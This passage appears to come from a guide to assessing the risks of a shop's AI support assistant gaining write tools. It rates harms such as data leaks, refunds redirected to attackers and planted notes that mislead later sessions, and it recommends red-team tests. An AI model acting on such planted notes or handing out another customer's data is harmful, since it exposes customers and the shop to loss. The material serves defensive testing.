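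| Tests to rerun | Accuracy of answers; attempts to mislead the employee or leak data through the screen | The same with all tools present, plus forbidden calls, delayed attacks, long sessions and recovery from a bad write |

The new attackers don't need to know anything about prompt injection. A customer who falsely claims to have returned a coat is using an old trick, and the assistant only makes it easier to try. Downstream users count as assets because, like Ben with his refund, they can suffer the loss even if no data leaves the shop.

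The shop can then rate individual harms. In the next table, "low" means somebody would normally stop the harm before it happened. "Medium" means the shop would probably notice within a week and could undo most of it. "High" means the shop couldn't undo it or probably wouldn't notice within a week. These ratings are also judgments, and another reviewer might reasonably change several of them.

| Harm | Read tools only | New tools, no new safeguards | New tools, with safeguards | Main safeguard |
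|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee believes a misleading answer | Medium | Medium | Medium | Showing the original ticket beside the answer |
| An outsider receives another customer's data | Low | High | Low | Each session opens only the record of the ticket's author |
| A refund goes to an attacker | Low | High | Low | The customer confirms a new account from the old email address |
| An order becomes "returned" without a return | Low | High | Low | The warehouse must have scanned the parcel |
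| A planted note misleads a later session | Low | High | Medium | The assistant's notes stay separate from the staff's |
| The assistant saves a wrong value by mistake | Low | High | Medium | The customer receives a notice showing the old and new values |
| A reply contains a false promise | Low | High | Medium | An employee approves replies that mention money |

The low rating for leaked data holds only if each session handles one ticket. If an employee asks the assistant to work through fifty tickets in one session, it can open fifty records, and the rating returns to high unless a person checks each reply. The risk of a false promise stays at medium because people who approve many messages miss things, as the testers in Anthropic's study did.

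Time to detection deserves as much attention as the error rate. If errors occur steadily, the number of wrong records that nobody has noticed yet is about

changes per day × share that are wrong × days until somebody notices.

Suppose the assistant makes 200 changes a day, 0.5% of them are wrong, and each error takes 30 days to be noticed. At any time, about 30 wrong records are in use. If notices to customers cut the delay to three days, the number falls to three. A model that made a tenth as many errors would give the shop the same improvement, but the notices are probably easier to arrange.

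### Tests to rerun

Some tests don't need a model. A programmer can write a short script that sends forbidden calls directly to the software behind the tools, as if an attacker controlled the model completely. The script might request Ben's record during Ann's session, or try to change a refund account without confirmation. The software should refuse these calls every time. The test is easy enough to run after any change in the table of events, and a single failure means a safeguard is broken.

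Other tests have to include the model. The shop should let testers adapt their attacks and choose their own goals, with every tool available, and should check outgoing traffic and saved records as well as the assistant's answers. At least one test should plant a false note in one session and look for its effects in the next, and another should run long enough to trigger compaction. The tests should also include ordinary tasks, because someone will be tempted to switch off a safeguard that blocks half of them.

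The shop should also rehearse a recovery. Someone changes the refund account of an invented customer without warning the staff, then measures how long they take to notice. The staff then find every payment, email and note that relied on the false account and correct what they can. If they can't trace those effects, the shop should not let update_record change refund accounts until they can.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance recommends expanding an agent's access in stages and reducing it again after failures. The shop could first let update_record change only delivery notes, then also order statuses that the warehouse can confirm. Each added field would count as a tool update and need its own approval.
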